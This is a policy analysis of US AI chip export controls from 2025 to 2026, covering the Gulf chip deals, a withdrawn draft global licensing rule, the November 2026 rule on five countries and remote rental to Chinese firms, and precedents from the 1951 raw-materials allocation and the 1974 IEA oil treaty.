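On his Gulf tour in May 2025, President Trump began negotiating chip exports. The amounts the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia received would depend on what they offered in return. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this "Compute Diplomacy" and sees the approvals that followed as a precedent. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have extended parts of this method worldwide, then withdrew it.

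### The 2025 agreements

The agreement with the UAE centers on the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building and will run with American companies, according to a Commerce Department release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*.

The deal is usually said to cover 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* attributes that figure to press reports by Reuters and others, which described a deal that was still pending, and notes that the official statements did not even name the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that G42 would keep 20%, or 100,000 chips a year. If all 500,000 had been GB300s, one year's imports would have been 38 times what the diffusion rule's country cap allowed the UAE in three years.

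The White House announced no guarantee, although SemiAnalysis also described the number as a "guaranteed import quota." A guarantee would have been an allocation, which would have been very valuable in a shortage.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE agreed to build or pay for data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion.

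This matching condition makes sense if money and electricity are the main constraints on American data centers, but it works badly if the main constraint is the supply of chips. To install 100,000 chips at home, the UAE would have to finance American data centers with room for roughly 100,000 more. Unless that money only replaced what American companies would have spent anyway, each chip the UAE imported would add global demand for a second one.

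Saudi Arabia's agreement went through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Humain was to receive 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. By November the company was planning for 600,000, though some of these were for sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Chips for US sites need no export license.

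### What BIS licensed and what has arrived

On November 19, 2025, a few hours after Humain announced its plan for 600,000 chips, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That was about a third of G42's reported share for a single year and 6% of Humain's plan.

The 35,000 chips were still a lot compared with what the diffusion rule would have allowed. They are equal to about 133,000 H100s, which is 2.7 times the country cap and a third more than a company with national validated end user status could have had in one country at the end of 2025. But the ceiling for such companies would have risen to 270,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, about twice the November license. A Gulf company that had won approval under the Biden rule might have ended up with a larger allowance than the license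 provided.

The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to both licenses but did not list them in its statement. G42 is also testing a system that is supposed to track every workload on its chips and give US officials a live view of who is using them, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the system voluntary. Another government would therefore find it hard to tell what it would have to accept to get a similar license.

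Deliveries took longer. Humain's first chips arrived at the end of December, according to *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (Saudi Gazette, 2025). The UAE's ambassador confirmed a first batch only in May 2026, a year after the agreement. Neither announcement gave a quantity. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 chips drawing up to 84 megawatts, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). They plan to install the first of these before the end of the year and begin large deployments in mid-2027. The November license would cover all 27,000 chips.

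The UAE needs more chips than G42's license allowed. The 35,000 chips it covered would use about 110 megawatts at Humain's ratio of about 3 kilowatts per chip. Al Otaiba said in 2025 that the campus would open 200 megawatts in 2026, and his embassy now puts the figure at 500. G42 could have filled only about a fifth of the 500 megawatts under its license. American companies' chips or further approvals would be needed to fill the rest.

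The UAE is also replacing the planned single-site campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites because Iran named the campus as a target, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters.

### License-free chips for approved buyers in the UAE

In July 2026 BIS stopped limiting how many AI chips the UAE's most important buyers can receive. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can import the chips without a license. So can eight American companies operating in the country: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

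The exemption is narrower than the UAE's new status as a favored ally suggests. Other companies in the UAE still need licenses, although BIS said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that sellers must check every end user against the approved list, and that state-owned companies do not qualify as government agencies. G42 and Core42 will lose their automatic approval on April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then.

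BIS gave several reasons, and only some concerned chips. It praised the UAE's export controls and said its officer there worked closely with local authorities. It also cited the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and Emirati direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion." The White House had put that investment at $35 billion in 2023. The larger figure presumably includes money the UAE has promised but not yet spent, which shows how loosely officials can count investment when they approve chip sales in return for it.

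Saudi Arabia and the UAE had identical licenses in November, but eight months later only the UAE moved into the favored group. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the member of the UAE's royal family behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump crypto company. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule would end debate within the administration over licenses for companies like G42.

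### The draft worldwide rule of March 2026

Before it exempted these buyers, the Commerce Department considered making negotiation standard for large orders everywhere. It never published the draft, so everything known about its contents comes from journalists.

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS had submitted it as a final rule. The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan only as a "more streamlined framework" to replace parts of the diffusion rule. On March 5 the Commerce Department said on X that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. On March 13 the government's website showed that BIS had withdrawn the rule but gave no reason.

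Bloomberg reported the draft's contents on March 5. Companies would have needed US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), which warned that officials might change or shelve the draft. The size of the order would have been the main factor in how hard permission was to get.

Installations of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a simplified review, with exemptions for some buyers. That is more than twice the 448 that the diffusion rule let a company import each year as small orders. For larger installations, the buyer would have needed clearance from the Commerce Department before the seller could apply for a license. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, these buyers might also have had to disclose their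 business activities and let American officials inspect their sites.

The draft's strictest terms covered exports that would give one company more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, and they required that country's government to take part in the approval. According to TrendForce's summary of the Bloomberg report, Washington would have approved such exports only to allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. The draft did not specify how much investment would count as a match.

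Reuters also saw a document, and its account differs from Bloomberg's on two points. Reuters reported that exports of 200,000 chips or more might require investment or security guarantees, while Bloomberg reported both. Reuters also reported that even foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need government-to-government assurances. The two outlets may have seen different versions or interpreted the same unfinished text differently.

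It is also unclear who supported the draft. After the withdrawal, a US official said the rule "was always a draft," and a former official thought the administration was divided. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a White House official told Axios that the text did not reflect Trump's position on chip exports. The withdrawal may therefore have been a victory for officials who wanted to sell more chips, and allies' objections may have played little part. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that people who knew the draft said it seemed burdensome, the same complaint the administration had made about Biden's rule.

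### A French order for 250,000 chips

Suppose a French company wants 250,000 GB300s for a data center near Marseille. Together the chips have a TPP of 15 billion, equal to about 950,000 H100s, and they would need nearly 800 megawatts at Humain's ratio of power to chips.

Under the diffusion rule, France was in Tier 1 and had no cap. The company would have signed the Tier 1 certificate, and the seller would have sent it to BIS, as the rule required for large orders. The seller could then have shipped all 250,000 without a license, and the French government would have had no part in the sale.

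Under the draft, the company would have had to go to the French government first. The government would have opened talks with the United States and offered security commitments, and someone in France would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. If US officials had asked for the same terms as in the UAE's agreement, the investment would have had to pay for another 800 megawatts of data centers in the United States, though they could have asked for less or more. The seller could have expected a license only after these talks.

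| French company's order | Diffusion rule | March 2026 draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GB300s | Certificate kept by the seller, no license | Simplified review, possibly an exemption |
| 50,000 GB300s | Certificate sent to BIS, no license | Advance clearance and then a license, possibly with assurances from Paris |
| 250,000 GB300s | Certificate sent to BIS, no license | Talks between governments, security commitments and matching investment |

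The company might have avoided the top threshold by putting 150,000 chips in France and 100,000 in Spain, since Bloomberg described a limit for one company in one country. Two French companies could also have bought 125,000 each. Splitting the order over several years might have worked under Reuters' account, which refers to exports of 200,000 chips, but it would have been less likely to work if officials counted chips already owned. Few European companies were planning anything so large, but the British company Nscale was planning to supply about 200,000 of these chips to Microsoft.

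The draft would have been better for Poland in one respect. In the earlier example, a Polish company's order for 10,000 GB300s was too large for what remained of the country's cap. Under the draft, the order would have needed clearance and a license, but it would not have had to fit under a national cap. It would also have received the same formal treatment as a French order.

### Bargaining compared with a published cap

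A buyer can plan around a published cap, even a low one. In the Gulf, the reported figure was 500,000 chips a year in May 2025, the November license was for 35,000, and by the following July some buyers had no limit. A company deciding in June 2025 how large a building to put up could not have predicted either change. The French company would have had a similar problem under the draft, because it would have had to commit to land and power before knowing how much American investment would be enough.

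But published caps are predictable only if they last, and BIS abandoned the diffusion rule after four months. A signed agreement between two governments may survive a change of policy better than a regulation that one of them can repeal. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute made a similar point to Hancock, arguing that agreements between governments would keep the Gulf deals in place despite the turmoil at Nvidia after Jensen Huang's departure. Hancock nonetheless found Gulf governments worried that Washington might become more reluctant to approve further exports.

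Bargaining gives Washington much more leverage than the diffusion rule did. Under the rule, a Tier 2 country could gain at most a doubled cap by cooperating, so it had little reason to offer more than that was worth. In negotiations, US officials can keep asking for more. They can also approve chips in stages, as they did with the 35,000, or set an expiry date, as they did for G42, so the other side still needs something from them.

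Buyers also have some leverage. The UAE had money, energy and a useful military position, and it got unlimited imports for its main companies within 14 months. A government without these advantages would do worse. Poland could not have promised $1.4 trillion, and it might well have preferred a fixed cap that did not depend on its wealth. So although the draft set the same thresholds for every country, it would probably have treated allies less equally in practice than the diffusion rule did, at least for very large orders. The diffusion rule was openly unequal between tiers, but a rich country in Tier 2 could not simply buy a larger national cap.

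Bargaining also makes it easier to add demands unrelated to chips. The White House announced the UAE's AI agreement together with Etihad's $14.5 billion order for Boeing aircraft, a $4 billion aluminum smelter in Oklahoma and $60 billion of oil and gas projects. The joint announcement does not prove that the chips depended on the other deals, since governments often announce many deals at once during a state visit. The July 2026 rule is better evidence of a link, because BIS listed Emirati investment in aviation, metals and energy among its reasons for easing export controls.

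Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the March draft could help control the spread of the technology, but he feared that the administration would use worldwide licenses "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security." In the French example, US officials could have held up the chips until France gave way on a digital tax or a tariff, and France would have had no published standard by which to show that it had already done enough.

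A published cap would not rule out such pressure, since the diffusion rule also attached conditions to raising the cap. But a country that refused those conditions would have kept its basic allowance, whereas under the draft, a French company that wanted more than 200,000 chips would have had no basic allowance for the excess.

### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after BIS withdrew the draft, another part of the Commerce Department invited companies to submit proposals under the American AI Exports Program. Trump had ordered the program in July 2025 to promote "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data storage, cloud services, models, security and applications. Groups of companies submit the packages and name the countries or regions they want to sell to.

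The March announcement allowed two kinds of consortium, according to Fudan University. A "pre-set" consortium offers the whole package on a continuing basis, while an "on-demand" one forms for a particular deal and covers only the parts that deal requires. Companies had 90 days from April 1 to submit proposals.

For an ally, the main attraction is financing. Under the Commerce Department's October 2025 Federal Register notice, selected packages get priority access to federal support, which can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. The support goes to the American sellers, but it could make a data center cheaper for a foreign buyer or make a bank more willing to lend to that buyer. The department also asked the public whether it should create a "trusted partner" program for foreign countries and companies, and what benefits that status should bring.

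The notice does not guarantee any country a quantity of chips. Every package must comply with export controls, so a Saudi buyer would still need a license for the chips even if the Commerce Department had selected the package. Selected packages get priority for federal money and other government help, but the notice does not require Nvidia or any other supplier to fill their orders first. In a shortage, a subsidized loan might help an ally bid for chips, but the ally would be bidding against other allies with the same kind of loan and against American cloud companies that hardly need one.

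## The November 2026 rule on five countries and rented computing power

BIS issued the rule now in force, but in its press release it credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, removing the diffusion rule and creating two new license requirements. One covers advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The other covers chips going to any data center worldwide that will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

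It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately. BIS can still revise it in response to public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where other rules use "AI". According to a footnote, an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the older term with the new one. The rule's "SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips such as the H100.

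### Licenses for five countries

All five countries were in Tier 2 of the diffusion rule, along with about 145 others. Chip exports to ordinary buyers in most of those others, including Poland and India, now need no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security singled out the five because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion."

The requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transactions. Microsoft can therefore bring any number of GB300s into Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian company, or a French or Japanese company that builds there, needs one for a much smaller order.

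This requirement depends on where the chips are going, so a Malaysian company that builds a data center in Germany does not need a license under it. The diffusion rule, by contrast, applied a company's home tier to its foreign sites too.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it listed possible consequences, including new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system and restrictions on the country's own exports to the United States. Restrictions on its exports could cost Malaysia far more than losing chips for its data centers. Its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion (roughly $57 billion), according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

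The rule also affects chip designers in these countries. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are data center AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places where AI chips require a license. A Singaporean company that designs another kind of advanced chip could have more trouble getting it made.

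### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia already needed a license to buy advanced chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian or American owner. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

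The November rule leaves much of that position in place and controls the chips instead. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to supply more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Sellers, foundries and data centers must investigate who owns their customers. BIS will review applications case by case.

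This part of the rule also applies to American companies. Microsoft's data center in Malaysia can receive chips without a Malaysian license, but Microsoft cannot rent more than the threshold amount of computing power to Chinese companies without permission.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small for AI development, with about a tenth of the TPP of the cluster that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. It could still run a trained model for many people. Based on the IAPS estimate for DeepSeek, 760 H200s, which have the same TPP as 760 H100s, could in theory serve about six million users a month.

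The threshold covers running models as well as training them, so the new rule is stricter in this respect than the diffusion rule, which mostly did not restrict running models.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system, but it will be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models.

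Like the diffusion rule's country cap, the threshold allows fewer chips as they get faster. It equals 200 GB300s, which fit in three racks and draw well under one megawatt. By comparison, ByteDance's expected lease in Malaysia was for 628 megawatts.

Data centers that were already supplying more than the threshold amount have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions." That threat is strong for an operator that plans to buy more American chips but weaker for one that has all it needs. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable, so an operator might dispute that it needed a license.

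### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia. It imported all of them before the rule took effect and rents 500 to a Chinese AI developer. Those 500 have a combined TPP of 7.9 million, so the company does not need a license.

The developer then asks for 400 more. This would bring the total to 900 chips and about 14.2 million TPP, which is over the threshold. The Malaysian company could rent out about 250 of the extra chips without a license, but it needs one to provide all 400.

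This is true even if the 400 chips are already in the building and previously served a Malaysian customer. The rule covers a change of use after the original export, so the operator itself would have to apply even though no chip would move.

If the company instead bought 400 new H100s, the seller would need a license to send them to Malaysia, whoever the final customer was. If it knew about the Chinese developer, it would also need permission under the remote-access control. An American operator in the same position would be exempt from the license requirement but not from the remote-access control.

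Putting the extra 400 chips in a second data center would keep each site below the threshold only if the two were really separate. The rule combines the computing power of "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Renting the 400 chips to a different Chinese company would probably not help either, since the threshold applies to the total computing power a data center supplies to such companies. However, the Chinese developer could rent 500 chips from this operator and 400 from an unrelated one nearby, and neither operator would be over the limit unless their data centers were linked. A developer could in principle collect several thousand chips this way. They would be awkward to use for training one large model but would work well for running many copies of a finished one.

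### Megaspeed and the choice of countries

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reported allegations that Megaspeed had funneled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At $25,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy 300,000 H100s, while the diffusion rule's caps for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia totaled 200,000.

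The accusations involve both physical shipments to China and renting. Shipping the chips to China without a license was already illegal, but Garekar (2026) points out in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that it was legal to provide computing power from Southeast Asia to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The country licenses address the shipments, and the remote-access control addresses the renting.

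Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary after the FBI asked them to trace the company's purchases. They found unused server racks without the expected chips. Ang notes that this suggests the chips were never installed there, but it does not show where they went.

On November 23, a week after BIS released the rule, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts companies off from American chips, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). It also listed six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang the same day. He had resigned on November 12 after reports about his ties to Megaspeed.

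The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its full list of countries. According to a Semafor report described in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off adding Singapore several times until his department came under fire. So officials were already considering Singapore before the scandal. Megaspeed operated in all four Southeast Asian countries on the list, but that does not explain Brazil's inclusion.

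### The governments' responses

Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, did not publicly challenge Washington's right to set the rule. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that data centers should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data center services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

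After the United States blacklisted the Megaspeed companies, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to host them, lease space to them or do business with them. But Johari told parliament on December 1 that his officials could not enforce the American rules without knowing who was importing the chips, so Malaysia had proposed that the United States give it a list.

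His complaint points to a weakness in BIS's threat to punish countries that tolerate evasion. Under the new rule, American officials receive license applications from most buyers in Malaysia and reports on sales to American buyers there. Unless they share this information, they will have much better records of new shipments than Malaysia does, and Malaysia could be punished for missing a diversion that only Washington had the information to spot.

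On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept the same limit on Chinese or other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar said he had explained this position to Trump at a meeting in Manila.

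The condition he described differs from the November license requirement, which restricts chips entering Malaysia. He may have been referring to separate talks, or he may have confused the two. American chip companies have large packaging and testing plants in Malaysia. If Washington did obtain such a condition, allied buyers in Europe or Japan would lose direct access to whatever those plants produced.

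By December 6 Anwar had called the restrictions "quite worrying, although the situation remains under control for now." He had asked two ministers to find out how the restrictions would affect chipmakers, because tens of thousands of workers could be involved. According to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026), he was also working with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and seeking a common position within ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. When the diffusion rule came out, Malaysia and Singapore had mostly planned to deal with Washington separately.

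Singapore said it was studying the rule and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies." Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, raised the subject with the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau. Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, and its home affairs ministry complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests.

Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was "prepared" for the rule and would look more closely at data centers because Thailand did not want to become a transshipment hub. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their investments. Brazil is not in ASEAN, so it would have to negotiate separately even if the Southeast Asian countries took a common position.

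### Data centers and their lenders

Lenders reacted before BIS had published anything. On November 13, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited banking executives who said about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. Harithas had warned in 2025 that uncertainty over chips would especially hurt developers who rely on debt.

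The slowdown is affecting some projects more than others. Samuel Tan, who runs a Malaysian property consultancy, said in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. He expected mainly projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers or cannot show how they will comply to have trouble getting funding. Data centers with established customers and a wider range of services may be less exposed.

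An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data center project was more pessimistic and said up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen." This is one person's estimate, and some of the capacity may never have been needed. The former manager said operators sign for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, because the profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it.

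Malaysia still has a lot at stake. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, about $30 billion. Its 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. SemiAnalysis had projected 3,500 megawatts for 2027, though the larger figure presumably includes projects not yet built.

Some companies are waiting for BIS to revise or explain the rule. Serene Nah, the Asia-Pacific head of the American data center company Digital Realty, said the day after the rule's release that it was "still an interim rule." The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance on how to apply for licenses.

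### Congress and the Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress had tried to regulate access to rented chips before BIS did. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to a product as well as its export. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. The House passed the current version 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

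The bill apparently had not become law when BIS issued the November rule, which still works by controlling exports and transfers of chips. That approach is workable when an operator buys new chips. It is harder to defend when a Malaysian company gives a Chinese customer access to chips the company has owned for years, because BIS has to treat the change of customer as a transfer. The Act would let BIS regulate the rental directly, and an operator would have less room to argue that BIS lacked the power to do so.

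The rule does not end congressional pressure on the administration. Morrison Foerster notes that it came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also published the H200 licenses that month, drawing attention to BIS's approval of the sale of 75,000 Nvidia chips to ByteDance in China. Those chips provide nearly 100 times the computing power that a Malaysian data center can now rent to Chinese companies without a license.

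### Whether the five countries form a new tier

In practice, the five countries form a tier. A Malaysian company needs a license that an identical Polish company does not, because of where it wants to install its chips. The five countries rank above China, whose companies face restrictions wherever they operate, and below most of the old Tier 2. But this tier works differently from those in the diffusion rule, as Malaysia's case shows.

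| Transaction | Diffusion rule, if enforced | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 500 H100s | No license, if within its yearly small-order limit | License |
| A Malaysian company imports 20,000 H100s | License, with a presumption of approval until Malaysia reached its cap | License, with no country cap |
| An American cloud company builds in Malaysia | Up to 7% of its worldwide computing power, with universal status | No license and no ceiling, if the seller reports the sales |
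| A data center rents 900 H100s to a Chinese company to run a chatbot | Allowed for most customers | License |

Without a published cap, BIS could license far more than 50,000 H100-equivalents to Malaysian companies over three years, or almost none. Malaysian universities clearly lose out, because the diffusion rule would have let them import small orders without a license.

American companies gained the most. The 7% limit that Oracle had objected to no longer applies. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment," with strict licensing for non-American operators, including local ones, and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Malaysia may therefore end up with more chips than the diffusion rule would have allowed, but American companies will probably own a larger share of them.

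That would make it easier for Washington to limit diversion, because it has more control over American companies than over Malaysian ones. It would also leave Malaysian customers more dependent on renting computing power. If chips became scarce, BIS could refuse licenses to Malaysian-owned data centers while American-owned ones nearby kept receiving them, and the American owners could decide whether to serve Malaysian customers first.

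Membership of the new tier is also less predictable than under the diffusion rule, which fixed its groups in a published regulation. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that the new rule gives Lutnick "wide discretion" over which buyers need more safeguards. Lutnick can add a country without showing that it exceeded any published limit.

The UAE went from individual licenses to a list of approved companies that don't need them, and Singapore's request for "trusted access" could lead to a similar list that includes companies such as Singtel. Smaller Singaporean cloud companies left off the list would still have to apply for a license for every shipment.

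## Two cases of allies dividing scarce supplies: raw materials in 1951 and oil after 1974

None of the US chip rules entitles another country to a share of the supply. The United States joined agreements that did set such shares for industrial raw materials in 1951 and for oil in 1974. Governments used the raw materials plans, though these were loose and temporary. The oil treaty is still in force, but by the end of 1994 its members had never applied its exact formula for sharing oil.

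### The shortage of 1951

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, set off a rush for metals and other materials. According to *International Materials Conference* (1951), a summary in an academic journal, the shortage worsened after Chinese forces entered the war. Governments feared that some countries in the joint defense effort would run short, and many asked for international coordination. *The International Material Conference in Retrospect* (1957) notes that the American economy was already close to full employment when the war began. Weapons factories therefore had to compete with ordinary manufacturers for the same copper and nickel.

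The International Materials Conference started work in Washington in February 1951. *The International Materials Conference*, an account from April 1952, describes how it was organized. A Central Group monitored raw materials in general and set up committees for particular ones. The group's members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Australia, India and Brazil, plus two regional organizations representing the Americas and Western Europe. There were seven committees, including one for copper, lead and zinc and another for manganese, nickel and cobalt. Each usually had about a dozen of the main producing and consuming countries as members, and 27 countries took part altogether.

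### How the committees set each country's share

A committee first had to find out how much material was available and how much each country wanted. The copper, zinc and lead committee drew up a questionnaire on needs and production in 1951 and 1952, according to a Conference statement in Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. It also wrote to governments outside the committee with a significant interest as producers or consumers. The committees then recommended a tonnage of each scarce material for each country for the next quarter, and governments decided whether to accept it.

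The plans covered all production available to member countries, including metal that a producer would have used at home. Britain's cobalt allocation for the last quarter of 1951 was 329 tons, and 265 of those came from its own production, according to Hansard. A producing country was therefore not supposed to take all it wanted and share only the rest, as a right of first refusal allows.

The committees recognized three kinds of need: defense, strategic stockpiles and essential civilian use. Governments could exaggerate all three. They could call more of their factories essential, and a stockpile has no obvious maximum size. The copper, lead and zinc committee recommended against stockpiling in early 1952, according to the American Institute of Mining, Metallurgical, and Petroleum Engineers' *Reporter* (1952). The committees also often asked governments to conserve scarce materials and restrict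 what manufacturers could use them for.

Countries with more industry needed more metal and received larger shares. Britain's copper allocation for the last quarter of 1951 was 91,960 tons. Israel's for the second quarter of 1952 was 100 tons, according to JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952). Britain had about 30 times as many people as Israel, but its allocation was more than 900 times as large. Allocating metal by existing need makes it hard for a country with little industry to expand it during a shortage, although Israel got more copper and zinc in 1952 than in 1951.

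### What governments received

The Conference owned no metal, so its members had to carry out the plans themselves. A producing country could limit its exports to each customer, and a consuming country could limit purchases by its manufacturers. The Conference itself reported that members carried out most of the allocations as planned.

The British figures are broadly consistent with that, but they also show that an allocation did not guarantee delivery. Britain expected 83,900 tons of its copper allocation to be available that quarter, 9% less than the full amount. It expected its full nickel allocation of 5,088 tons, and 578 tons of molybdenum, a metal used to strengthen steel, although its molybdenum allocation was 538 tons. The extra may have been metal left over or delivered late from the previous quarter. These are one government's forecasts, and they do not show whether any country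 took more than its share.

### American objections and the end of the Conference

American officials found it hard to explain to manufacturers at home why scarce materials should go abroad. In talks with Lord Cherwell, a British minister, they considered giving Britain steel and asked for aluminum, copper and tin in return. According to the State Department's record, an American official warned of pressure from US companies that could not get enough steel. Many of these companies lacked the copper and aluminum they needed to use more steel, but the public did not know this and would conclude that helping Britain had served to "curtail or shut down industry here." Some members of Congress objected to the Conference on similar grounds.

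The steel deal was separate from the Conference, which had no committee for steel, aluminum or tin. But the Conference did allocate copper, so a similar side deal for copper could have changed the shares its committee had recommended.

The Conference wound down as the shortages eased. High demand had encouraged new production. A February 1952 trade article, republished by the metal-finishing website NMFRC, cited a forecast that the United States and friendly countries would produce about 205,000 more tons of copper a year from 1954. The article also included a forecast that a reopened plant in Cuba would increase nickel supplies by 15% in 1953.

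A British minister told Parliament that by November 1952 some committees were closing, but the Conference was still allocating copper, nickel, cobalt, sulphur, tungsten and molybdenum (Hansard (1952)). The Conference ended in 1953, after markets had become more stable. Cooperation was probably much easier because governments had to accept limits for only about two years and could see that more supply was coming.

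### The oil treaty of 1974

Western governments had no working arrangement of this kind for oil in 1973, when Arab producers stopped deliveries to several industrial countries. The price of crude rose by almost 400%. The official history of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) first 20 years quotes Ulf Lantzke, the agency's first head, who later wrote that Western countries had reacted "in almost total disarray" and had tried to secure preferential treatment for themselves. In November 1974, 16 countries, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, set up the agency under a treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*.

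The treaty requires each member to hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of its net imports, up from 60 before 1980. Members must also have plans ready to reduce consumption quickly, for example by lowering speed limits or rationing fuel.

Sharing is meant to start when the group loses supplies equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption. Each member then has to cut its consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the loss reaches 12%. Reserves cover the rest of the loss, and members redistribute the available oil so that all can make the same percentage cut.

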